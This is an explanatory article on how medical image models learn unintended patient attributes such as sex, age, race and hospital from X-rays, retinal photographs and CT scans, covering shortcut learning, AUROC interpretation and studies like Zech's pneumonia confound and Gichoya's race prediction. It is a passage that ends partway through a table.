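# Image Models That Learn Unintended Patient Attributes from Medical Images

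## How image models pick up attributes nobody asked for

Medical image models are programs that take a scan, an eye photograph or a slide of tissue and return a prediction, usually the probability of a disease. Developers build them by training a neural network on many past images, each paired with its recorded diagnosis. Attributes are facts about the patient or the scan other than the diagnosis the doctor is looking for, such as sex, race, insurance type and the make of the scanner. The same images also contain a good deal of information about attributes. In 2018 researchers predicted age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the retina, a result that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) cite as an example of the power of deep learning in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*,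 Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which radiologists had generally thought impossible.

### From pixels to a prediction

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 numbers, and fed them to DenseNet-121, a common network design with close to seven million adjustable weights. The grid passes through a long series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The second-to-last layer outputs the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole image. In the standard DenseNet-121, this list has 1,024 numbers.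 The final prediction layer multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The numbers in the embedding have no labels, so nobody can look through the list and find the entry for fluid around the lung or the entry for sex.

Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values or at values learned from everyday photographs. Developers run labelled X-rays through the network and compute a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Zech and colleagues used the standard choice, cross-entropy. If the network assigns a patient probability *p* of having pneumonia, the loss is −log *p* when the patient has it and −log(1 − *p*) when the patient doesn't. For a patient with pneumonia, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. An algorithm then calculates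 which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, makes a small adjustment, and repeats this over the whole collection until performance on a separate set of images stops improving.

### How to read an AUROC

A finished model is usually evaluated by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC can also measure how well a model predicts an attribute such as sex. For example, if a model gives two women scores of 0.9 and 0.4 for "female" and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the woman scores higher in three of the four woman–man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

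An AUROC is different from the percentage of people a model classifies correctly, and converting one into the other requires assumptions. Suppose the two groups are the same size, their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and means *d* standard deviations apart, and the cut-off is midway between the means. Then the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2) and the share of correct classifications is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. (The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two noisy scores with each other, while classification compares one noisy score with a fixed cut-off.) An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to *d* ≈ 0.74 and about 64 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to *d* ≈ 2.66 and about 91 percent correct.

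Group sizes affect how often a positive prediction is correct more than people tend to expect. In the Stanford X-rays that Glocker and colleagues studied, 7 percent of the scans came from Black patients. A model with an AUROC of 0.97 and the midway cut-off would classify 91 percent of each group correctly, but only about 43 percent of the scans it flagged as coming from Black patients would actually come from them.

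### Shortcuts and confounders

The loss formula contains a label and a probability, but no term for how the network arrived at that probability. Two changes of weights count as equally good if they lower the loss equally, even if one makes the output respond to cloudy lung tissue and the other makes it respond to a letter in the corner of the film. Developers generally supply images and labels without specifying how to get from one to the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, gives this as the first of several reasons why models learn shortcuts.

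In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned their position. Either position or shape was enough to label every training picture correctly, so nothing in those pictures could have favoured shape.

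When several features predict the label, a network tends to learn the easiest one. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) discusses this tendency as "simplicity bias". According to the Darmstadt survey, a network may also rely on an irrelevant feature because it is less noisy than the relevant one and so predicts the label better in a given dataset. This can easily happen with medical images, where signs of disease are often faint.

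The clearest hospital example comes from Zech and colleagues, who pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 percent carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent did. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the rest came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone would predict the pneumonia label with an AUROC of 0.861. A network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95 percent of the NIH X-rays. It was helped by a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most other patches of the image were also enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

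The pneumonia network trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both hospitals together. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. The pooled score was most likely higher because the network was partly sorting patients by hospital.

In this example the token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The hospital is a confounder, a third factor that connects the token and the label, because it determines which token appears on the film and has its own rate of pneumonia. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut itself, and the Darmstadt survey sensibly recommends against this.

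Zech and colleagues made the case much stronger with a follow-up experiment. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5 percent at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases (the last score could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73), but the direction of the change is clear.

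External validation tests a model on data from a source it was not trained on, as in Indiana, and it exposes many shortcuts. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance when tested at new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues make failure on new data part of the definition of a shortcut, which seems too narrow for medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays with that label show a tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube. Such a network could pass external validation at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere use the same treatment, but it would miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

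*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible tokens and tubes alongside scanner make and surgical skin markings. It also lists cues that people cannot see, including traces of sex and race in brain scans. If a disease label is more common in one sex or racial group in the training data, a model can use those traces to predict the label, just as it can use a token.

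### Recoverable, encoded, used, harmful

Gichoya and colleagues state that their study of race established no new disparities in model performance, but in the same passage they write that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". That statement combines several claims that need separate evidence. An attribute is recoverable if a model trained to predict it from the image can do so better than chance. It is encoded if someone can read it from the embedding of a model trained for something else. It is used if changing only the attribute information would change the diagnostic output. Whether that use harms patients is a separate question.

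To show that an attribute is recoverable from medical images, researchers train a model to predict it and test the model on new patients, preferably from another hospital. A successful test does not identify what in the image carries the information. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans, with moderate accuracy. Knees do not show whether someone avoids beans, but Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, describes models picking up differences in X-ray equipment, clinical site and even the year of the X-ray. Even if race is recoverable from an image, a model trained to detect pneumonia may not retain it, because its training never rewarded predicting race and its layers can discard whatever does not help with pneumonia.

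To test whether a disease model discards information about a patient attribute, researchers freeze the model, collect its embeddings and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from them. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports such tests on models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin disease, where probes could predict age, race and sex. Probe results need a baseline, however. Glocker and colleagues predicted race from their disease model's embeddings with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80. Embeddings from a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and those from a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Information about race can therefore remain in the embeddings even if disease training did nothing to preserve it.

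A model may encode information without using it in its predictions. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane that differ in colour and shape. One slanting line separates blue points from orange ones, and a different slanting line separates circles from crosses. Both tasks need both coordinates, yet knowing a point's shape does not help to guess its colour. Similarly, an embedding can contain a lot of information about race while the prediction layer weights it in a direction unrelated to race.

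To show that a model uses an attribute, researchers would have to change the attribute information, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody can do that cleanly to a real patient's scan, so they approximate it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and measures how the model's fairness across groups changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, instead subtracted from the embeddings whatever a linear formula could predict from the attribute, then retrained the disease classifier. Sex was readable at an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was less readable, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018. The subtraction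 was incomplete, since a non-linear network could still read sex from the altered embeddings at 0.97. The result therefore covers only linear use, but it is enough to refute the assumption that strong encoding means heavy use.

A model can use a patient attribute without harming patients. Age is related to the probability of many diseases, and a model that ignored it could well be worse for everyone. Showing harm requires a comparison of missed diagnoses and false alarms between groups of patients, at the cut-off a clinic would apply and with labels that somebody has checked, and ultimately evidence on what happens to the patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at Berkeley quoted in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images*, points to algorithms that learned from patients' own reports of pain. In X-rays, they found sources of knee pain that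 radiologists miss, disproportionately in Black patients.

A model can perform unequally across groups even when it hardly uses the attribute that defines them. Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC between racial groups that averaged 0.069, but removing race from the embeddings changed performance by an average of 0.0015. The gaps varied with how common each finding was in each group. Bad labels may also cause gaps. Glocker and colleagues note that if doctors have systematically misdiagnosed one group, the training data contain that error, and rebalancing the sample won't remove it.

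### Self-reported race and the recurring datasets

In these studies, race is the category a patient reports or a hospital records. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct, shaped by how people identify themselves and how others perceive them. It does not measure ancestry, and genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. The recorded category is arguably still the right one for research on bias, since people discriminate without knowing anyone's genetic ancestry. It can be rough in practice, though. Kim and colleagues, for example, took each patient's most frequent entry across hospital admissions and collapsed the entries into four groups.

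Most of the evidence comes from a few large collections:

- **CheXpert**, from Stanford, holds 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations that software extracted from radiologists' reports, as *CheXpert* (2019) describes.
- **MIMIC-CXR** covers 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*.
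- **NIH ChestX-ray14**, the source of the NIH images in the pneumonia example, contains 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients and grew out of the eight-disease collection in *ChestX-ray8* (2017).
- **UK Biobank**, which Sudlow, Gallacher and colleagues (2015), in *UK Biobank*, present as an open resource on diseases of middle and old age, recruited more than 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010; *Retinal Vascular Tortuosity and Diameter Associations with Adiposity* puts the number with retinal photographs at 68,550.

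## Sex, age and systemic disease read from photographs of the eye

Eye clinics photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, mainly to look for eye disease. The picture, called a fundus photograph, shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from it. It also shows the macula, the area for detailed vision, with the fovea at its centre. High blood pressure and diabetes leave marks on the vessels, so doctors had good reason to expect these photographs to show traces of general health, but they did not expect them to reveal the patient's sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, call that possibility "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas".

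### The 2018 study

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2018) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. According to their 2017 preprint, 48,101 of the patients came from UK Biobank and 236,234 from EyePACS, a US service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. The team averaged the predictions of ten networks and tested them on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients. The training labels included sex, age, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The researchers therefore intended the networks to predict sex, though it was surprising that the networks could do so.

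| Attribute | With the photograph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Age | average error 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Current smoking | AUROC 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | average error 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c | average error 1.39 percentage points | 1.67 points |

The HbA1c figures come from EyePACS and the others from UK Biobank. The preprint's abstract gives a slightly different error for systolic pressure, 11.23 mmHg. "Without it" means chance performance for sex and smoking, and the error from guessing the average patient's value for the rest. Using the photograph cut the error by more than half for age, but by only 22 percent for systolic pressure and 9 percent for body mass index.

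Even those smaller gains look better than they are, because guessing the average is easy to beat. Blood pressure rises with age, so a network that can estimate age from the retina can beat the average without detecting any sign of blood pressure itself. A fairer baseline is a prediction from age, sex and a few routine measurements, without the photograph.

Poplin and colleagues compared their network with standard risk factors for predicting major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, in the five years after the photograph. The network scored an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for age alone and 0.57 for sex alone. A simple model with age, sex, systolic pressure, body mass index and smoking scored 0.72, and adding the photograph raised this to 0.73. SCORE, a European risk calculator, scored 0.72 with or without the photograph. The photograph therefore added almost nothing to what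 a nurse can collect with a questionnaire, a scale and a blood-pressure cuff. However, only 105 patients in the test set had an event, so each figure is uncertain by about 0.04 or 0.05 in either direction, and the study could have missed a small benefit.

### Predicting sex in other patients

Both of Poplin's test sets came from the same two sources as the training data, so the 0.97 for sex is not an external validation. In 2021, Korot's team of clinicians trained their own model to predict sex and tested it on photographs from an outside hospital. They used a Google service that designs and trains a network without the user writing any code, and gave it 173,819 UK Biobank photographs of 84,743 people. (The abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs, but the paper's tables show that it is the number of people.) The model had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 percent on later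 UK Biobank photographs. Its accuracy was 78.6 percent on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

Nearly all of that drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, who made up 43 percent of the Moorfields group. The model was right for 85.4 percent of patients with a healthy fovea and 69.4 percent of the others. Moorfields also used a different type of camera, and its patients were about eight years older on average, but neither difference can matter much if accuracy on healthy eyes was within about a point of the UK Biobank result. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for telling sex. That is plausible, since a hole or scarring there changes the anatomy. But UK Biobank volunteers are mostly healthy, so the model also had few diseased eyes from which to learn how the sexes differ.

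Korot's team also ran the model on 714 UK Biobank photographs that retina specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it was still right on 77 percent of them.

In Singapore, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a new network to predict sex from photographs of Malay, Indian and Chinese adults aged 40 and over (*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*). They had 172,170 photographs of 9,956 people and held back a fifth of the photographs for testing. The network scored 0.87 on single photographs and 0.94 when the team combined all of a person's photographs. It did better on people under 65 (0.96) than on older people (0.90). The test patients came from the same study as the training patients, so the result shows that sex is recoverable in another population, but not that a network trained in one country works in another.

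Betzler and colleagues think their network relied mainly on the optic disc. It did best on photographs centred on the disc, and its AUROC fell to 0.69 on 649 photographs without the disc. But those photographs showed the outer retina, so they probably also lacked other useful anatomy. Betzler and colleagues accept that the disc and the fovea may both matter.

Some of the anatomical differences between men's and women's eyes are known. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a formula that predicts the sex of people over 40 with 80.4 percent accuracy from 42 hand-defined measurements, such as vessel angles and colour around the optic disc. On average, women have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc. Because these are only average differences, they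 help explain why ophthalmologists without special training do no better than chance. The formula is also less accurate than the best neural networks, so there are presumably other differences still to be found.

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could identify sex from photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The study used 2,967 EyePACS photographs, selected so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, HbA1c and disease severity. Without this matching, a network could score above chance by detecting differences in age or disease severity between the sexes. A network first trained on everyday photographs scored 0.72, and one first trained to identify sex from healthy eyes scored 0.75.

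Those scores are far below 0.97, but the training set had only 2,071 photographs. The same group had earlier scored 0.73 with 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Disease evidently does not remove the information about sex, which suggests that some of Korot's drop came from training on healthy volunteers. Delavari and colleagues also suggest that retinopathy may add sex differences, because their heat maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The evidence for this is weak, because the confidence intervals for 0.75 and 0.73 overlap almost completely and a heat map shows where a network responds but not what it responds to.

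### When a model predicts sex or age instead

The researchers in all these studies deliberately trained their networks to predict sex. In Qatar, a model learned sex when it was supposed to predict something else. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on four photographs from each of 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank. Despite the small sample, the networks predicted age with an average error of 2.78 years and sex with an AUROC of 0.97. The team also tried to predict blood pressure, HbA1c, body fat, cholesterol and hormones.

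They measured these results with *R*², the share of variation between people that the predictions explain, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Testosterone reached 0.54, the highest of any body measurement, but a simple formula using only age and sex predicted it better than the network did from photographs. When the team trained separate networks for each sex, *R*² fell to 0.03 in women and 0.04 in men. A network trained on a mixed sample half the size of the original still reached 0.48, so the smaller samples were not the main reason for the drop. The original network was distinguishing men from women and predicting a typical testosterone level for each group.

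A network could get a high *R*² for testosterone just by detecting sex and predicting the average for each. If a share *p* of the sample is male and average testosterone differs by Δ between men and women, sex alone accounts for *p*(1 − *p*)Δ² of the variance. In the Qatar sample, 41 percent of participants were men and testosterone had a standard deviation of 9.3 nmol/L, so a gap of about 14 nmol/L between the averages would give an *R*² of 0.54, even if the network could not predict which men had more testosterone than others.

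The results for blood pressure were stronger. Predictions from the photograph were more accurate than those from the age-and-sex formula, and networks trained within one sex still reached an *R*² of 0.44 in women and 0.19 in men. But age accounted for part of the result. The original network's *R*² was 0.40 across everyone, 0.23 to 0.30 within the age groups under 50, and 0.04 in people over 50. Some decline is natural when ages are similar, and each group had only about 150 people. Even so, the network explained almost none of the variation in blood pressure among the over-50s, the patients for whom an estimate would be most useful.

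A model that predicts smoking may also be relying partly on sex and age. On the Japanese island of Kumejima, Yamashita and colleagues found that smokers had more "masculine" retinas than non-smokers according to their sex formula. The difference disappeared when they looked at men and women separately, because 69.5 percent of the men smoked and only 15.1 percent of the women did. In that group, labelling every man a smoker and every woman a non-smoker gives an AUROC of 0.78, higher than the 0.71 that Poplin and colleagues got from UK Biobank photographs. Smoking rates in Britain differ much less between men and women, so sex cannot fully explain the UK Biobank result. But Poplin's team compared that result only with chance, so it is unknown how much of it comes from sex and age.

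*Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* reports a model that identified patients taking particular classes of medicine, including common blood-pressure drugs, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82. It may have done so indirectly, by detecting the damage that led to the prescription or the age at which people usually get one.

### Blood sugar, kidneys and anaemia from the front of the eye

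Disease studies are much easier to interpret when they include a comparison with age and sex from the start. Several of the best use photographs of the outside of the eye, which show the pupil, iris, eyelids and white of the eye. In *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs*, Babenko, Mitani and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 145,832 people with diabetes in California and tested it on three groups from other states. The network scored 0.70 to 0.73 for poorly controlled blood sugar (an HbA1c above 9 percent). Three formulas that didn't use the photograph scored 0.65 to 0.66. Two of them used age, sex, race or ethnicity and years with diabetes, and the third used only age and sex.

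The practical gain is modest. Among the 5 percent of patients whom the network ranked highest in the largest test group, 67 percent had poor control, compared with 54 percent of those whom the formula ranked highest. A blood test would show whether each patient had poor control.

The team found hints that the signal was biological. Heat maps for blood sugar highlighted the white of the eye on either side of the iris, where small vessels are easy to see, and earlier studies had linked diabetes to changes in those vessels. The network also did slightly better at higher blood-sugar cut-offs, while the formula stayed at 0.65. Diabetes also affects pupil size, but adding pupil size to the formula barely helped, so the network was not just measuring pupils.

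Babenko, Traynis and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye*, extended the method to blood tests for other organs. They trained the network on data from 49,015 patients with diabetes in Los Angeles and, before looking at the results, chose nine tests to evaluate. The table shows how much higher the network's AUROC was than that of a formula that didn't use the photograph.

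| Condition | Los Angeles, diabetes | Atlanta, with and without diabetes | Atlanta, diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe protein leakage into urine | +0.082 | +0.132 | +0.117 |
| Moderate anaemia | +0.194 | +0.073 | no data |
| Moderate or worse kidney disease | +0.085 | no significant gain | no significant gain |

The journal version, *A deep learning model for novel systemic biomarkers in photographs* (2023), reports very similar gains after some changes to the data. The kidney result shows how age can make a real signal redundant. The Atlanta patients were older, and because kidney function declines with age, age alone identifies moderate kidney disease fairly well. When Babenko and colleagues looked for severe kidney disease, the photograph improved the AUROC in all three groups, by 0.107 to 0.170.

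The comparison formulas were fairly weak, though. The team fitted all of them to the Los Angeles patients, and the Atlanta versions left out how long patients had had diabetes. One used only age and sex. A clinic with full medical records would probably gain less from the photograph than these comparisons suggest.

The prediction of anaemia has the most convincing biological explanation. Anaemia makes the lining of the eyelids pale, and doctors check for this by pulling down the lower lid. The network's photographs were taken without pulling down the lid, but some of the same tissue is visible in them. When the team retrained the network on greyscale pictures, anaemia was among the predictions that worsened most, as expected if the network had been using paleness. Liver disease is similar, because jaundice turns the white of the eye yellow. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis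 of Systemic Diseases* reports AUROCs above 0.90 for cirrhosis and liver cancer from close-up photographs of the front of the eye.

Models can also detect anaemia from retinal photographs. One that combined the photographs with age, sex, race or ethnicity and blood pressure scored 0.88, according to *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*.

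### Retinal foundation models

Most of these networks either learned one set of labels from scratch or were first trained on everyday photographs. A foundation model first learns from a large and varied collection, and other researchers then adapt it to their own tasks. RETFound, the best-known one for the retina, learned by filling in hidden parts of retinal images, which requires no diagnoses.

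In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) adapted RETFound to predict age in 71,343 UK Biobank participants. The model's average error was 2.85 years per person, compared with Poplin's 3.26, but part of the improvement comes from averaging several photographs of the same person. On single photographs the error was 2.99 years. The Qatar team had reached 2.78 years in 2020 with a small conventional network, although in a younger population photographed under more uniform conditions. The foundation model seems to improve accuracy, but not dramatically.

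Doctors can ask a patient's age, so Trofimova and colleagues studied the errors in a network's age predictions. If the network predicts an age of 65 from a 60-year-old's retina, the extra five years may reflect poor health. The team calculated this gap for each participant, corrected it for the network's tendency to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, and followed the participants' health records.

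People with older-looking retinas were more likely to die and to develop several diseases, including stroke, dementia and the lung disease COPD, even after adjustment for age and the usual cardiovascular risk factors. The risk rose by 3 to 20 percent for each standard deviation (roughly four years) of the gap between retinal age and actual age. Adding this gap made the model significantly better at ranking people by their risk of death, stroke and COPD. For the other outcomes, including cardiovascular disease as a whole, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

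A retinal measurement can be linked to heart disease without helping much to predict it. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* describes another estimate of retinal age, RetiAGE. The quarter of people with the oldest-looking retinas had a 142 percent higher risk of cardiovascular death than the quarter with the youngest-looking ones, after adjustment for actual age. However, 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence aided analysis of retinal imaging may predict cardiovascular mortality* summarises a study in which adding retinal measurements to the Framingham score, a standard risk calculator, did not improve its predictions. Age, smoking and blood pressure already separate most high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so the photograph adds little information.

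RETFound's results for specific diseases are harder to judge. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* lists AUROCs of 0.79 for heart failure, 0.75 for stroke and 0.67 for Parkinson's disease. All three diseases become more common with age, so we cannot tell how much the retina contributed without the AUROC for predicting them from age and sex alone in the same patients.

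### Traces of the camera and the clinic

Equipment is another possible source of a false disease signal, like the metal token in Zech's pneumonia X-rays. EyePACS photographs came from several makes of camera in clinics with different patients, so any network trained on them could learn such a signal.

Trofimova and colleagues found signs that their age model had learned more than ageing. When they tested it on participants in the Rotterdam Study in the Netherlands, the average error rose to 3.35 years, and the model underestimated age by about two years on average. The camera or its settings may be responsible, but the Dutch participants may also have had healthier retinas. Within UK Biobank, the model's embeddings contained more information about image colour than age alone would explain. The gap between predicted and actual age was also linked to *OCA2*, a gene involved in eye pigmentation.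 The model was not trained to predict pigmentation, and eye colour should not make a person biologically older.

Gerrits and colleagues used photographs from the Qatar Biobank, which took them all at a single site with the same type of camera, ruling out differences between camera types. Sex and age were as predictable from these photographs as from those in other studies, so those signals do not depend on differences between clinics. The photographs also predicted blood pressure and HbA1c better than age and sex alone did, which makes these two measures the strongest candidates in that study for a real sign of disease in the retina.

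## Race read from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Sex and age change the body in known ways, but radiologists knew of nothing in an X-ray that would reveal race. Before 2022, the evidence on whether models could identify it was limited and mixed. Gichoya and colleagues mention a network that could tell American from Chinese patients by their chest X-rays, though those X-rays presumably also came from different hospitals. They also mention a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that could not identify race.

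### Networks trained to predict race

In a 2022 study, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Because race was the training label, the results show only that it can be recovered from the images. The chest X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR (17 percent Black patients), CheXpert (5 percent) and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (47 percent), with about 209,000 patients in all. The networks classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The team excluded Hispanic patients, because hospitals recorded them in different ways, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

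The CT scans, mammograms, and neck and hand X-rays included too few Asian patients, so the networks trained on them only distinguished Black patients from White ones. The CT network learned from the scans of 512 participants in a US lung cancer screening trial, and it scored each cross-sectional slice of a scan separately. Averaging the scores over a whole scan raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96 on new patients from the trial, from 0.80 to 0.87 on patients at Emory, and from 0.83 to 0.90 on patients at Stanford.

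| Image | Patients | AUROC, same source | AUROC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | about 209,000 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 1,326 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | no test |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91 | no test |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 | no test |

The study's abstract reports 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammography, and describes these results as "sustained under external validation conditions". That slightly overstates the evidence, because the top of each range comes from patients in the same collection as the training data, and the mammography network was never tested on images from another hospital. The mammography figure was also different in the study's preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race* (2021), which gave 0.84 in one table and 0.91 in another. The hand X-ray result is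 based on about 140 test images and has a confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.89.

The chest X-ray result is solid, though. A network trained in Boston also worked in California and Georgia, and networks trained in those states worked in Boston. A network that relied on one hospital's metal tokens should have done much worse elsewhere, as Zech's pneumonia network did. Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on images from a single hospital site or a single type of equipment, and those networks still predicted race well. Whatever the networks detect is therefore common to several American hospitals.

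### Testing the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cause. In one approach, they predicted race from a suspected cause alone. If body size explained the result, for example, a model given only each patient's body mass index (BMI) should predict race about as well as a model given the X-ray.

| Information used in place of the image | AUROC for race | AUROC with the image |
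|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.55 | above 0.95 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | up to 0.61 | above 0.95 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | up to 0.57 | above 0.95 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

The team also held suspected causes roughly constant. Within BMI groups, the Emory network still scored 0.92 to 0.99. In the preprint, the mammography network scored 0.76 to 0.84 within the four standard grades of breast density, compared with 0.84 overall. Among MIMIC-CXR X-rays labeled "no finding", meaning the radiologist reported nothing wrong, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95.

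These tests rule out BMI, the listed diseases and breast density as the main explanation. They are weaker evidence against body build and general health as explanations, because the recorded values are much less detailed than the image. Two people with the same BMI can carry fat in different places, and an X-ray shows some of that difference. The 14 disease labels omit severity and most chronic illness, so two patients with "no finding" may still differ a lot in health.

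In one apparent exception in the study, a network's AUROC for Black patients fell to 0.75 when the team trained it on a version of MIMIC-CXR in which the racial groups had the same distribution of diseases. If removing the disease differences caused the drop, those differences would explain much of the network's ability to predict race.

The "no finding" result makes that hard to believe. Everyone in that group had the same disease label, yet the network barely lost accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues report that it learned from 35,307 such images. Matching groups on disease means discarding patients, and MIMIC-CXR has only 1,935 Asian patients to match. A smaller training set would lower the AUROC by itself. Training a network on an unbalanced sample of the same size would show whether the smaller size explains the drop, as the same test did for testosterone in the Qatar eye study.

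Gichoya and colleagues also considered whether the networks were detecting the cumulative effects of discrimination and hardship on health. If so, race should be easier to predict in older people, who have had more time to build up those effects. The team found no appreciable difference between age groups. The preprint's figures do show a small rise, from 0.90–0.92 in patients aged 20 to 40 to about 0.95 in those aged 60 to 80, before a slight drop in the over-80s. But the 60-to-80 group also had by far the most training images, so the figures are not strong evidence for or against the idea.

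### Removing parts of the image

Gichoya and colleagues also tested whether networks could identify race without the brightest parts of an X-ray. Dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, and some earlier research had found higher average bone density in Black Americans than in White Americans. The team capped every pixel at 60 percent of full brightness, which turns the brightest areas a uniform grey, and trained new networks on the resulting images. These networks scored 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, so they did not need the brightest pixels to identify race. However, the cap leaves the outlines of the bones in place, and the team acknowledges that some bone tissue may have remained visible.

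The researchers also divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid. The preprint gives the AUROC for telling White patients from the others. Blacking out any one square before training made almost no difference, with every score at 0.90 or 0.91. This rules out a marker in one corner as the explanation. When the networks had only a single square, enlarged to full size, the scores depended on where it came from:

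| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

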